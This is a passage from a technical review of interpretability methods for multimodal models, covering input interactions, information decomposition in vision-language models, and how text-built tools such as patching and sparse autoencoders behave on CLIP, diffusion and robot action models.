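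The number of selections doubles with every input, so 60 inputs allow about $10^{18}$ selections. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) introduced FIxLIP, an approximation for CLIP that covers pairs within and across modalities. Banzhaf interactions use the same contrast as Shapley interactions but weight the backgrounds differently. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) tested a more efficient estimator on 200 COCO image-caption pairs, each with 60 to 72 patches and words. The estimator made between 1,000 and 100,000 calls to CLIP and approximated the interactions better than the original regression method.

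For CLIP, the source of the cross-modal interaction is known in advance. With image vectors $a_1$ and $a_2$ and text vectors $b_1$ and $b_2$, all of length one, CLIP's score is their inner product, so

$$\Delta = a_1 \cdot b_1 - a_1 \cdot b_2 - a_2 \cdot b_1 + a_2 \cdot b_2 = (a_1 - a_2)\cdot(b_1 - b_2)$$

CLIP combines the modalities only when it compares the image and text vectors, so a high score for a patch and a word shows that they helped make those vectors similar, but it cannot reveal a circuit that combines them. In a VLM, the combination can happen in any layer of the language model, and the same scores would not show where.

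### Redundant, unique and synergistic information

A single contrast can be close to zero because overlap and joint use cancel out. Partial information decomposition (PID), which Williams and Beer introduced in 2010, tries to measure them separately over a whole set of inputs. It starts from mutual information, the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. With image $X_1$, text $X_2$ and output $Y$,

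$$\begin{aligned}
I(X_1, X_2; Y) &= R + U_1 + U_2 + S \\
I(X_1; Y) &= R + U_1 \\
I(X_2; Y) &= R + U_2
\end{aligned}$$

$R$ is redundant information, which the image and the text each supply alone. $U_1$ is information unique to the image, $U_2$ is information unique to the text, and $S$ is synergistic information, which only the two together supply.

Model A is a case of pure synergy. It outputs "yes" when the photograph and the question match, which makes it a form of XOR. If the four combinations are equally common, someone who sees only the photograph or only the question has an even chance of guessing the answer. Each input alone gives 0 bits, and the pair gives 1 bit. Since none of the four quantities can be negative, $R$, $U_1$ and $U_2$ must all be 0, which leaves $S = 1$.

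The equations usually don't have a unique solution because they contain three measurable quantities and four unknowns, so solving them requires an added rule for one of the unknowns. Suppose a photograph shows a red or a blue card, the prompt says "cat" or "dog", and the model replies with the color and the word, such as "red cat". Each input gives 1 bit of information about the reply, and the pair gives 2.

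Williams and Beer's rule, $I_{\min}$, takes the smaller of the amounts that the two inputs supply about each possible reply and averages them. Both inputs narrow four replies to two, so the rule gives 1 bit of redundancy, no unique information and 1 bit of synergy, although the card and the word concern different things. Bertschinger and colleagues (2014) instead define synergy as

$$S = I(X_1, X_2; Y) - \min_{Q} I_Q(X_1, X_2; Y)$$

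where $Q$ runs over all distributions that keep the relation between each single input and the output. This rule gives 1 unique bit to each input and no synergy. That fits the card example better, but researchers have not agreed on one rule for all cases, so a synergy figure means little without its definition.

### Synergy across the layers of a VLM

Several studies from 2026 apply PID to VLMs. *A Comprehensive Information-Decomposition Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models* (Xiu, Luo and Nakayama, 2026) examines 26 models on four sets of multiple-choice questions, using the definition by Bertschinger and colleagues. For each question, Xiu and colleagues recorded the model's probabilities over the options with both inputs, with noise replacing the text embeddings, and with noise replacing the image embeddings. They then used a neural estimator to compute the four terms.

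Redundancy and image-unique information were small everywhere. Synergy was high on MMBench, a test of general visual reasoning, and POPE, a test of recognizing whether objects are present. On these two tests, models with more synergy were more accurate, with rank correlations of about 0.75. Synergy was lower on PMC-VQA, a medical test, and Reefknot, a test of whether models invent relations between objects. The InternVL and Qwen models had relatively more synergy, while Gemma 3 and Cambrian depended more on information from the text alone.

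Part of this synergy follows from the format of the test. If the answer is the letter B, a model that sees the photograph without the list of options has no basis for choosing B over C. Any use of the photograph then counts as synergy, whether the question requires combining image and text in a subtle way or just naming an object. Xiu and colleagues also found that models with more synergy lost more accuracy when the image was removed (correlations of 0.81 on MMBench and 0.74 on POPE). These results support a link between synergy and reliance on the image, but removing one input cannot isolate the interaction between the two.

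They applied the logit lens to each layer and decomposed the resulting predictions to track synergy through the model. Synergy typically peaked in the middle-to-late layers, dipped, then rose sharply at the last layer. Text-unique information built up until the second-to-last layer and then fell. They left out Qwen2.5-VL-7B and InternVL3-8B because the lens gave no meaningful intermediate predictions for them. Even in the other models, measured synergy may be low in an early layer only because the lens decodes that layer poorly. The probing studies that Lin and colleagues reviewed suggest that global interactions between modalities are easiest to find in intermediate layers, while upper layers emphasise local details or text biases.

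Xiu and colleagues also repeated LLaVA-1.5's training. Synergy stayed low while only the adapter was learning and rose once the language model was also trained on questions about images. They describe their results as correlational, since PID is computed from inputs and predictions and does not identify what produces the predictions.

*How Vision Becomes Language* (Wu, Zhang and Zhou, 2026) seems to reach the opposite conclusion about LLaVA-1.5-7B. On six kinds of question from GQA, image-unique information peaked in the first layers and then declined, while language-unique information rose sharply from about layer 19 and made up 82% of the total by the last layer. The abstract reports synergy below 2%, but the paper's figures for the last layer imply shares from about 2.5% to 11%, depending on the task.

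The two studies used different sources as well as different definitions. Xiu and colleagues decomposed the model's predictions in terms of the original image and text embeddings. Wu and colleagues applied the $I_{\min}$ rule to the average activation at the image positions and the average activation at the question positions in the same layer. By the late layers, the question positions have attended to the image. If the question positions computed model A's match between photograph and question in layer 15, they would contain the whole answer at layer 31, and the image positions, which cannot attend to a later question, would contain none of it. The measure would label that bit language-unique even though it originated as pure synergy.

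Wu and colleagues' result is therefore compatible with a strong interaction between the inputs. It suggests that the outcome of that interaction ends up at the text positions. Their estimated totals range from about 14 to 32 bits, but a choice among GQA's 1,800 answers contains at most 10.8 bits, so the absolute figures should not be read as information about the answer. Wu and colleagues present the method as a proxy for tracking changes across layers.

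They also blocked attention from question positions to image positions in LLaVA-1.6-7B. They predicted that if visual information normally moves along this route, blocking it would raise image-unique information, synergy and the total. Only two of the six tasks matched all three predictions. In a task that compares attributes, image-unique information fell by 86%, and in two other tasks the total fell slightly. The intervention shows that the route affects the measures, but it only partly supports their account of how.

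### Video, sound and mismatched pairs

Some of the difficulty with multiple-choice questions disappears if the question stays fixed. Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Modality Interaction in Multimodal Language Models via Partial Information Decomposition*, did this for models that take video $V$, audio $A$ and a text instruction $T$:

$$I(Y; V, A \mid T) = U_{\text{video}} + U_{\text{audio}} + R + S$$

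The model receives the instruction for every prediction, so the decomposition compares only what the two sensory inputs contribute. The table gives the results on music video questions designed to require both sound and picture, with accuracy in percent.

| Model | Video-unique | Audio-unique | Synergy | Accuracy | Accuracy without audio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA-1.5 7B | 1.35 | 0.60 | 0.22 | 57.8 | 56.2 |
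| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 1.25 | 0.55 | 0.21 | 52.0 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 1.42 | 0.65 | 0.32 | 62.0 | 58.0 |

Synergy accounts for only 10–13% of the total, and redundancy is below 0.01 throughout. Fang and colleagues call this a bottleneck in combining the senses. However, removing the sound lowers accuracy by only 1.6 to 4 points, so many of the questions may not need both inputs, and a model can show little synergy on questions it answers from the picture.

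Video-unique information rose first, and synergy increased mainly in the later layers. In one example, the researchers kept the video and sound but replaced the question "Is the violin playing the high pitch?" with "Which instrument is being played?" Late-layer synergy fell considerably, while the earlier contributions of each input changed little. The researchers also ran the two-input analysis on 20 VLMs and broadly reproduced the patterns Xiu and colleagues reported, including the late rise in synergy.

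The measure had some practical value in fine-tuning. Fang and colleagues gave more weight to examples that seemed to need both image and text but showed little synergy, and less weight to examples that the model could answer from text. With this weighting, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 64.3% on MMStar, a visual reasoning test, compared with 62.0% after ordinary fine-tuning. Its synergy was also higher, though Fang and colleagues do not claim that this caused the gain. On Gemma 3 12B, synergy barely changed and the score fell from 56.2% to 54.3%.

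Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2026) define the terms geometrically in *GeoPID*. They find the main directions along which a layer's visual and text tokens vary, then remove the 128 strongest from the representation at the last input position. Their synergy score is the amount of information about the answer that remains with the correct photographs, minus the average amount that remains when the photographs are shuffled among the questions. Across 22 VLMs and 14 benchmarks, the score was higher on questions that required both the image and the text.

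Shuffling photographs changes only one modality. If a photograph alone supplied part of the answer and that part reached the remaining space, shuffling would remove it and it would count as synergy. The score therefore measures dependence on the right photograph, which may or may not involve interaction. Kim and colleagues also raised accuracy by an average of 7.63% in relative terms by amplifying the image-unique directions, but this gain is evidence about the use of images rather than about synergy.

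### Attention heads with mixed inputs

Qin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MLLMs Hallucinate when Information Distribution Drifts in Synergy Heads*, applied a four-run design to single attention heads. They computed each head's output with both inputs intact ($H_{11}$), with noise at the visual positions ($H_{01}$), with noise at the text positions ($H_{10}$) and with noise at both ($H_{00}$). Their approximation of synergy is

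$$1 + \text{Sim}(H_{11}, H_{00}) - \text{Sim}(H_{11}, H_{01}) - \text{Sim}(H_{11}, H_{10})$$

where $\text{Sim}(a,b) = \tfrac{1}{2}(1 + \cos(a,b))$. Since $H_{11}$ has a similarity of 1 to itself, this is the interaction contrast with "similarity to the normal output" as the score.

Qin and colleagues caution that this score is not a true measure of synergy. A head that only adds its inputs can get a nonzero score because cosines are not additive. Suppose a head outputs $(1,0,0)$ when the image and text positions both contain noise, the real image adds $(0,2,0)$, and the real text adds $(0,0,2)$. The similarity to the full output $(1,2,2)$ is 0.67 with no real input and 0.87 with either input alone. The formula therefore gives −0.08, while the ordinary contrast is zero.

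Qin and colleagues labelled heads as visual or language when one type of position clearly dominated, set aside heads with little effect, and called the rest "synergy heads", the term in the paper's title. These are also not the heads with the largest contrast. "Mixed heads" would be a more accurate name. When a model mentioned objects missing from the picture, the balance between visual and text information in these heads differed from its usual value. Rescaling the two contributions lowered the share of captions with an invented object from 51% to about 37% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, and from 25.0% to 23.1% for Qwen2-VL-7B. The balance within mixed heads therefore affects false descriptions, but the experiment does not establish that these heads compute an interaction.

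Correlation between tokens is an even less direct measure of interaction. In *Structural Graph Probing of Vision–Language Models*, He, Zhuo and colleagues (2026) found that the activations of visual and text tokens became more correlated with depth in several VLM families. They present this as a descriptive statistic. Adding the same vector to every token would raise the correlation without making the photograph's effect depend on the question.

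### From an interaction in the output to its mechanism

A contrast in the output can arise in several ways, one of which is that an attention head selects part of the image. In the earlier example of frozen attention, the wing added 4 to the "goldfinch" logit when the question was about the bird and 0.5 when it was about the branch. If a second photograph has no such wing and adds nothing under either question, the contrast is $4 - 0.5 - 0 + 0 = 3.5$, which is the part an attribution graph wrongly assigns to the wing.

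An MLP can also combine inputs that arrive as a plain sum. Suppose the image and the text each add 1 to an activation $x$ when they contain the relevant item. A unit that computes $\text{ReLU}(x - 1)$ then outputs 1 if both items are present and 0 in the other three cases, which is a contrast of 1. The head that delivered the image information has a contrast of zero, but removing it would destroy the interaction in the output, so a component can be necessary for an interaction that occurs elsewhere.

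Researchers could separate these cases by removing only a component's own interaction. They would record its activation $a$ in all four runs, then repeat the run on $(I_1,T_1)$ with

$$a'_{11} = a_{12} + a_{21} - a_{22}$$

in its place, where the subscripts give the photograph and the question. This is the activation that the component would have had if the two effects simply added up. If the output contrast shrinks, the component's own interaction contributed to it. An ordinary ablation would remove everything the component passes on, including the image information that a later layer needs. The edited activation might be one that the model never produces, so the test would need controls with edits of the same size.

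The layer and head studies above give a rough picture in which synergy mostly rises in the later half of the network. They do not identify the components that create this synergy, and naming the concepts that interact would require studying SAE features rather than layers and heads.

### Is this the strongest case for new tools?

The argument in favour is that single-site patching, the logit lens and a text-trained SAE can all work perfectly and still fail to distinguish model A from model B. For the earlier problems, researchers mostly fixed a tool built for text by using better reference vectors or counterfactuals. Here the tools don't measure the interaction at all, so the researcher has to define a new quantity, which is the third of the four degrees of change.

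But words also interact with each other. Suppose the score is a language model's estimate that a review is positive, and the reviews are "The film was good", "The film was not good", "The film was bad" and "The film was not bad". Scores of 4, 1, 1 and 4 would give the same table as model A, without any image. Patching only the adjective or only the negation would be the same mistake as patching only the photograph or only the question.

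The mathematics is not specific to images either. EMAP extends a general statistical method for splitting a function into separate and joint effects. Shapley values come from game theory, and PID was first used in fields such as neuroscience. Researchers have also measured interactions in language models. The paper on Banzhaf interactions mentions work that uses a sparse Fourier transform to scale up explanations of interacting words. *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (2026) computes the synergy between pairs of attention heads while models process text, and finds most of it in the middle layers. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026) notes that untrained networks lack this pattern, and that removing highly synergistic heads harms performance on complex tasks more than removing redundant ones. Both papers concern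 synergy between components rather than between inputs, and the decomposition covers only pairs of heads because a full decomposition is intractable.

The four-run design can also be applied to model components. *Empirical Margin Sensitivity* (2026) removes a set of attention heads, a set of MLP units, and then both from language models trained for medicine. In AlphaMed-8B, the effect of removing both was 1.8 units, or about 24%, smaller than the sum of the separate effects, so the two sets apparently overlap in function. This measurement has not been replicated.

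Interaction thus gives researchers good reason to define a new quantity but little reason to develop an entirely new method. They can already measure the contrast by patching the image under two questions, which uses a tool built for text and takes two additional runs. Multimodal models add a natural division of the input, between image and text, but the dispute over LLaVA shows that this division is ambiguous once text positions contain visual information.

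A researcher could compare the same interaction in both forms by running the four combinations of goldfinch and bullfinch with photographs, then with the sentence "The bird is a goldfinch" or "The bird is a bullfinch" in place of the image. If removing the interaction from the same heads and MLPs reduced both contrasts, a method for text would be enough to find the mechanism. If different components were responsible, the design would still work for both, but results from text could not replace those from images.

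## Models that lack the properties text tools rely on

A VLM outputs words whether it receives the goldfinch as a photograph or as a sentence, but many other multimodal models do not. CLIP returns a similarity score, a diffusion model returns an image, and a robot model returns movements. A researcher applying a text tool to these models therefore has to check which properties of text transformers the tool depends on.

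*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Mechanistic Interpretability of Vision-Language-Action Models* identifies seven properties that text tools rely on. Its abstract names five: one residual stream, one unembedding matrix, homogeneous layers, a single forward pass per output, and a verifiable target token. The guide sorts vision-language-action models (VLAs) into seven architecture types and finds that a VLA lacks between two and six of the seven properties, depending on its design. It then shows where the existing tools are safe to use, where they need a small adaptation, and where they cannot work without re-engineering.

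The same five properties can serve as a checklist for other models. For each property, the last column of the table lists a single-modality model that also lacks it.

| Property | CLIP | Diffusion model with a U-Net | π0.5 (robot model) | Single-modality model without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One residual stream | One per encoder | No | One for the VLM, one for the action expert | Translation model with an encoder and a decoder |
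| One unembedding matrix | No | No | Not for actions | Image classifier |
| Homogeneous layers | Within each encoder | No | Within each part | Convolutional network |
| One forward pass per output | Yes | No | No, 10 denoising steps | Text-only diffusion model |
| Verifiable target token | No | No | No | Image autoencoder |

Every row has an entry in the last column, so none of these properties disappears only when a model combines modalities.

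### Plausible numbers that have lost their meaning

The guide's main warning is that a tool can keep producing plausible numbers after a model has lost the property the tool relies on. OpenVLA-OFT, for example, is built on the language model Llama 2, but a small separate network turns its final activations into continuous movements. A researcher can still multiply those activations by Llama's unembedding matrix, because the dimensions match, and get a ranked list of words. But the robot never uses such a list, and its training didn't require the activations to stay aligned with the vocabulary.

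Grant and colleagues compared the activations of OpenVLA-OFT with those of the original OpenVLA, which, unlike OpenVLA-OFT, outputs tokens. On identical images, the average activations of the two models had cosine similarities above 0.999 in layers 1 to 15, but only 0.917 to 0.938 in the last layer. The two models differ most in the last layer, where the logit lens is exact for a text model because it repeats the model's own final step.

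Patching can also show no effect because the patch never reaches the model's computation. In some VLAs, the code that runs the robot bypasses the standard wrapper around each layer. If a researcher overwrites an activation at the wrapper, the robot's actions stay the same, and the component looks unimportant. SmolVLA has this problem, so Grant and colleagues had to intervene at a different place. They checked their set-up by writing back an unchanged activation and confirming that the output stayed the same. An intervention that never reaches the computation would also pass that check, so a better one is to write in a large random vector and confirm that the output changes.

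Grant and colleagues ran into the problem with ACT, the small model without language that they used as a control. Inserting activations from one task into another changed 0% of its behaviour, and the output was identical down to the last bit, so the intervention had no effect at that location. They accept that ACT cannot provide evidence on the question.

### CLIP and text descriptions of attention heads

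Vision transformers that only classify images also lack an unembedding matrix, as Joseph noted, so CLIP's lack of one isn't a result of combining images with text. Phrases from CLIP's text encoder can even be used as a substitute.

TextSpan, the algorithm by Gandelsman and colleagues, uses this substitute to describe attention heads. Like many tools for language models, it relies on the residual stream being a sum, which lets a researcher study each head's contribution separately. Let $c_1, \ldots, c_n$ be one head's contributions on $n$ images, after subtracting their mean, and let $r$ be the embedding of a phrase. The algorithm picks the phrase with the highest value of

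$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} (c_i \cdot r)^2$$

It then removes that phrase's direction from all the contributions and all the remaining phrases, and repeats the search.

In an invented example, a head's contributions on four images are $(3,1)$, $(3,-1)$, $(-3,1)$ and $(-3,-1)$. The bank contains "something red" at $(1,0)$, "a red car" at $(0.8,0.6)$ and "a scene at night" at $(0,1)$. Their scores are 9, 6.12 and 1, so the first choice is "something red". After its direction is removed, "a red car" becomes $(0,0.6)$ and scores 0.36, while "a scene at night" still scores 1 and is chosen second. The removal step keeps the list from filling up with versions of the same phrase.

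A description is poor if it accounts for little of the variation in the head's contributions. In the example, "something red" accounts for 9 of the 10 units. If the best few phrases accounted for only 2, they would still look like a sensible list, but they would miss most of what the head does.

According to a short review of the field in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (Wulff and Cangelosi, 2026), later work on CLIP has widely used sparse autoencoders, a tool built for text models, to separate CLIP's internal representations further. The interaction methods described earlier can divide CLIP's similarity score among image patches and words.

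### Diffusion models and cross-attention maps

A diffusion model lacks most of the five properties, and its repeated forward passes cause the most trouble. In a text model with 18 layers, there are 18 places to patch a whole layer. In a diffusion model with the same number of layers and 10 denoising steps, there are 180, and a change at one step alters the input to every later step. The network may then undo the change or amplify it.

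Cross-attention maps are an early method designed for this kind of model. At each step, every position in the unfinished picture gives an attention weight to every word of the prompt. Tang and colleagues added up these weights for Stable Diffusion, which gives one map per word:

$$D_w(p) = \sum_{t}\sum_{l}\sum_{h} A^{(t,l,h)}_{p,w}$$

Here $A^{(t,l,h)}_{p,w}$ is the weight that position $p$ gives to word $w$ in head $h$ of layer $l$ at step $t$, after scaling all layers' maps to the same size. For the prompt "a goldfinch on a branch", the map for "goldfinch" should be brightest over the bird.

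The sum over steps can hide when a word mattered. Suppose one position gives "yellow" a weight of 0.5 for the first 10 of 50 steps and 0.05 for the other 40, while another gives it 0.14 throughout. Both totals are 7, so the two positions look equally bright. But if the model settles colours early, the word probably mattered much more at the first position. To find out when the model settled the colour, a researcher has to keep the steps separate, which is a change of the third degree. Brightness also has the same limits here as on any other attention map.

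Some robot models now contain a diffusion model of this kind that generates movements instead of pictures. Wulff and Cangelosi studied two of them. In GR00T N1.7, separate cross-attention layers bring information from the image and the instruction into the part that generates movements, so a cross-attention map is easy to compute. π0.5 has no such layers. Its action expert (the part that generates movements) shares its attention with the VLM, and that attention is divided among words, image patches and action tokens. A word's attention weight in π0.5 therefore depends on how many other tokens are present, and can't be compared directly with a word's weight in GR00T.

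### How instructions affect robot models

The most extensive study of VLAs has changed considerably between versions. A workshop abstract by Grant and colleagues covered π0.5, OpenVLA-OFT and ACT, with more than 25,000 rollouts (complete attempts at a task). They concluded that vision "completely dominates language" and called the language pathway "read but not used". Robots given an empty instruction did about as well as robots given the right one, although a probe on the activations could tell the prompts apart with 99.3% accuracy.

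The latest version by Grant and colleagues adds SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, with more than 420,000 rollouts in total. Its results on empty instructions are very different. The table gives success rates in percent on two sets of tasks from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark. The scene usually reveals the task in the object set, but all ten tasks in the goal set share one scene.

| Model | Object set, correct instruction | Object set, empty | Goal set, correct instruction | Goal set, empty |
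|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0 | 31.6 | 92.6 | 5.8 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100.0 | 96.0 | 98.0 | 12.0 |
| X-VLA | 100.0 | 60.0 | 94.0 | 10.0 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0 | 70.0 | 97.0 | 0.0 |

Without an instruction, SmolVLA failed all 500 attempts on the object set. The revised claim is that most of these models give language less weight than vision when the scene makes the goal clear. This is more plausible than the original claim, since no model could tell which of ten tasks to do from a picture that looks the same in all of them.

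The models still follow instructions poorly. When Grant and colleagues told π0.5 not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 96.7% of 30 attempts. Changing the object's name in the instruction had no significant effect on where the robot's arm ended up. Even so, probes on the late layers of every model with language input could identify the type of prompt more than 99% of the time. But empty, negated and correct instructions differ in their words, so a probe can tell them apart even if the model hasn't represented what any of them means.

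In the injection experiment, Grant and colleagues recorded activations from π0.5's VLM during a run with the correct instruction, then inserted them into a run with an empty instruction. Success rose from 6% to 80% on the goal set, from 22% to 70% on the object set, and from 62% to 78% on the spatial-relations set, though this last increase was not statistically significant. They take this as evidence that visual context dominates. But the VLM processes the image and the instruction together, so the recorded activations may have supplied the missing instruction as well as visual context.

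Another of their experiments makes that explanation likely. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the VLM's activations. For each task, they averaged the difference between activations under the real instruction and under the filler, and reduced it to one direction. Adding that direction at layer 2 of π0.5's VLM led to success in 113 of 150 attempts, compared with 12 with filler alone and 6 with a random direction of the same size. Overwriting the activations at the instruction's positions led to 137 successes, almost as many as the 139 with the real instruction. Similar edits worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T, but not in OpenVLA-OFT.

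These are ordinary patching and steering with a new counterfactual input, the filler, so the change is of the second degree. The experiment tests whether an edit can supply a missing goal, but not whether it could override a competing instruction.

### Measuring behaviour without a target token

A researcher studying a text model can track the logit of one word. There is no obvious equivalent for robot movements, and the choice of measure can change the conclusion.

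Grant and colleagues recorded activations while a robot did task A, then inserted them while it faced the scene for task B. They used cosine similarity to compare each resulting movement with the recorded movements for both tasks, and counted the scene as overridden if the movement was closer to task A's. They left out steps where the two similarities differed by 0.05 or less. The override rate was 99.6% for π0.5, 99.8% for X-VLA and 57.0% for GR00T N1.5.

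Including near-ties leaves the rate for π0.5 unchanged but lowers the rate for X-VLA, where 60% of all steps were near-ties, to 39.5%. GR00T's rate falls to 6.7% when measured by the speed and direction of the robot's hand, on fewer episodes. The intervention clearly disrupted all three models, since they almost never completed task B, but the measures agree only for π0.5 that it made the robot carry out task A.

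The researchers also tested π0.5 on a physical robot arm. They moved an object 10 to 15 cm from where it had been during recording and inserted the recorded activations. The arm went to the object's old position in all 50 trials. Without the insertion, it went to the object. The inserted activations seem to contain a path to a fixed location rather than an instruction to find the object. This result is more convincing than the percentages from simulation because the arm's movement can be seen without any similarity score.

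The lack of a target token matters differently in Wulff and Cangelosi's study. They changed instructions from LIBERO in five ways: replacing a word with a synonym, replacing it with a broader term (such as "fruit" for "apple"), reversing a direction, naming an object not in the scene, and deleting the instruction. They then patched the layers that generate movements in π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, using 10,000 time steps from recorded demonstrations.

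Both models generate movements by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement $x_1$ with random noise $x_0$, and the model learns to predict the difference $x_1 - x_0$. Wulff and Cangelosi used the squared error of this prediction as their output measure. Suppose the noise is 0.2 and the demonstration moves the arm left by 1.0, so the correct prediction is 0.8. If "left" is changed to "right" in the instruction, a model that follows it should move the arm by −1.0 and therefore predict −1.2. Its error against the original demonstration is then $(0.8 + 1.2)^2 = 4$, even though it followed the new instruction correctly.

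A large error therefore shows that the instruction influenced the movement, but not whether the model understood it, as Wulff and Cangelosi acknowledge. Reversing directions had some of the largest effects in early layers, and deleting the instruction also had a strong effect. Naming an absent object had a much smaller effect, which in GR00T was almost the same as that of using a synonym.

They describe their results as consistent with Grant and colleagues' claim that fine-tuned robot models are effectively vision-only. That claim comes from the earlier version of Grant and colleagues' work, and strong reactions to a missing instruction fit the revised version better.

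### When a shortcut works on one robot model and fails on another

Wulff and Cangelosi first estimated the effects with attribution patching, using only the slope at the corrupted activation, then checked a selection of layers with activation patching. The two methods agreed closely on GR00T, with a correlation of 0.946. On π0.5 the correlation was 0.089, which is indistinguishable from zero. For reversed directions in some of π0.5's layers, the estimated effect was close to zero or slightly positive, while the measured effect was strongly negative.

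A simple threshold can cause this kind of error. Suppose the output is $\text{ReLU}(a)$, the corrupted activation is −1 and the clean one is 2. The slope at −1 is zero, so attribution patching estimates an effect of $3 \times 0 = 0$, but the real effect is 2. Averaging the slope at five evenly spaced points on the way from −1 to 2 (−0.4, 0.2, 0.8, 1.4 and 2) gives 0.8, so the estimate becomes $3 \times 0.8 = 2.4$. Nikankin and colleagues used similar averaging to find circuits in VLMs. Nobody has reported trying it on π0.5, so a second-degree repair may still be enough.

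Both models combine images, language and movement, and both generate movements by flow matching, so neither feature alone can explain why the shortcut works on only one of them. Wulff and Cangelosi suspect that the way each model feeds the instruction into its action layers affects how it responds to language, but they treat this as a hypothesis because the two models differ in other ways.

They also compared activations before and after each change with centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures whether two sets of activations have the same pattern of similarities. In GR00T, reversing a direction had some of the largest effects on the movement but hardly changed the CKA score, so a researcher who relied on CKA would have concluded that the change had little effect. The score averages over many dimensions, so a small shift along the one dimension that steers the arm can leave it almost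 unchanged.

### Sparse autoencoders on discrete and continuous actions

The original OpenVLA divides each dimension of a movement into 256 bins and outputs seven tokens, one after another. Grant and colleagues trained SAEs on its activations, and these explained 87–96% of the variance. But when they replaced the activations at any layer except the last with the SAE's reconstructions, the robot failed every task. With OpenVLA-OFT, which has the same 7-billion-parameter language model but outputs continuous values, the success rate was 99.2%.

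They conclude that discrete actions prevent the use of SAEs, because a small reconstruction error can change which bin has the highest score, and the errors build up over the seven tokens. With 256 equal bins, however, landing in the neighbouring bin changes the movement by less than 0.4% of its range, so the explanation only works if errors cause jumps to distant bins or accumulate over many steps. OpenVLA-OFT also produces 56 action values in a single pass and never feeds one back in as input, so the experiment can't separate the effect of continuous values from the effect of producing them all at once.

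The 99.2% figure is also favourable. In the fuller test, which covered all 32 layers and four sets of tasks, OpenVLA-OFT succeeded an average of 80.1% of the time with reconstructed activations, compared with 95.4% without them.

This result goes against what one would expect from a checklist of properties. The original OpenVLA is the more text-like model, with a vocabulary and tokens that it chooses and produces in order. The SAE failed on that model and worked on the one that lacks those properties. Buurmeijer, Amo Alonso and colleagues found something similar with linear methods in *Observing and Controlling Features in Vision-Language-Action Models*. Features relevant to the robot's actions were hard to separate linearly in OpenVLA, but could be recovered accurately from π0.5, which combines a transformer with a flow-matching head. Small linear edits could also steer π0.5 while it continued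 to respond to its surroundings.

A change in how researchers write features back may avoid the problem with discrete actions. Instead of replacing the activation $h$ with the reconstruction, they can add only the effect of the edit:

$$h' = h + W_{\text{dec}}(z' - z)$$

where $z$ is the original list of feature strengths and $z'$ the edited one. If nothing is edited, $h'$ equals $h$ and the reconstruction error has no effect. Grant and colleagues used this formula when they removed individual features from other models. As they summarise it, Jin, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Grounded Sparse Autoencoders for Vision-Language-Action Policies*, made OpenVLA and π0.5 less successful by suppressing SAE features linked to events in the robot's behaviour. To measure a drop at all, they must have kept OpenVLA working with the SAE in place, so discrete actions do not rule out SAEs in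 general.

### Averaging over tokens

π0.5 generates 50 action tokens at a time, which together cover a stretch of movement. One way to simplify the analysis is to average the activations over these tokens, train an SAE on the averages and write the same reconstruction back to every position. The table compares this with an SAE that handles each token separately. It gives success rates in percent, averaged over layers and task sets.

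| Model | No SAE | Each token separately | Averaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 89.9 | 81.3 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 95.4 | 80.1 | 7.3 |
| X-VLA | 95.2 | 50.6 | 80.4 |
| SmolVLA | 67.3 | 67.2 | 66.4 |
| GR00T N1.5 | 83.9 | 80.0 | 82.6 |

In a workshop abstract, Grant and colleagues reported an 88% failure rate with averaging and called separate processing essential. In a larger set of five models, that advice holds for only two, and X-VLA does much better with averaging.

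The reconstruction error did not reveal the problem with π0.5. It was at most 5%, because the SAE was good at reconstructing the average it had been trained on. Suppose there are two tokens, $(2,0)$ for "reach" and $(0,2)$ for "close the hand". Their average is $(1,1)$. An SAE can reconstruct $(1,1)$ perfectly, but writing it back to both positions erases the order of the two movements.

The differences between models may also come from how the vectors were written back. The collapse disappeared on OpenVLA-OFT with the formula that adds only the effect of an edit, according to the latest version of the paper. In SmolVLA, the researchers could replace only what each MLP adds to the residual stream, which leaves the rest of the stream intact. This is a milder intervention than replacing the whole activation, and it could explain why SmolVLA seemed unaffected by averaging.

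Within the same model, X-VLA, averaging is harmless for action tokens but damaging for instruction tokens. Grant and colleagues repeated the test in which an edit supplies the missing instruction, after passing the activations through an SAE. X-VLA succeeded in 54 of 90 attempts when the SAE processed tokens separately. When both the SAE and the edit were averaged, it succeeded in 2, about as many as with a random edit.

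### A text-built tool that steers robots

In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025), Häon, Stocking and colleagues used a method from language model research to control a robot. Each neuron in an MLP adds a fixed vector to the residual stream whenever it is active. The researchers projected these vectors into the model's token space to get a list of words for each neuron, then grouped neurons whose words had related meanings. While the robot was working, they set the activations of one group to a chosen value.

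The method needed no further training. It worked on OpenVLA in simulation and on a version of π0 with a physical robot arm. Grant and colleagues report that it changed the robot's speed and how high it lifted objects. They identify the π0 version as π0-FAST, which outputs discrete tokens. Both models therefore still used a vocabulary for their output, as the method requires.

Grant and colleagues attribute the failure of SAEs on OpenVLA to the same property that helped here. Each tool depends on different properties, so a single ranking of architectures from easy to hard would be misleading. Speed and height are also simple targets. If a group of neurons labelled "fast" makes the arm move faster, the label is useful, but choosing between two objects on a table would be a harder test of whether such labels describe what the neurons do.

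### Multiple modalities or a different architecture?

Researchers can test whether a tool fails because a model combines modalities or because of its architecture by trying the tool on a model that has only one of these features.

The two versions of OpenVLA are an example of the first kind. They take the same images and instructions, but an SAE that works in one fails in the other, so the failure must come from how the versions produce actions. The same reasoning applies to attribution patching on π0.5 and GR00T.

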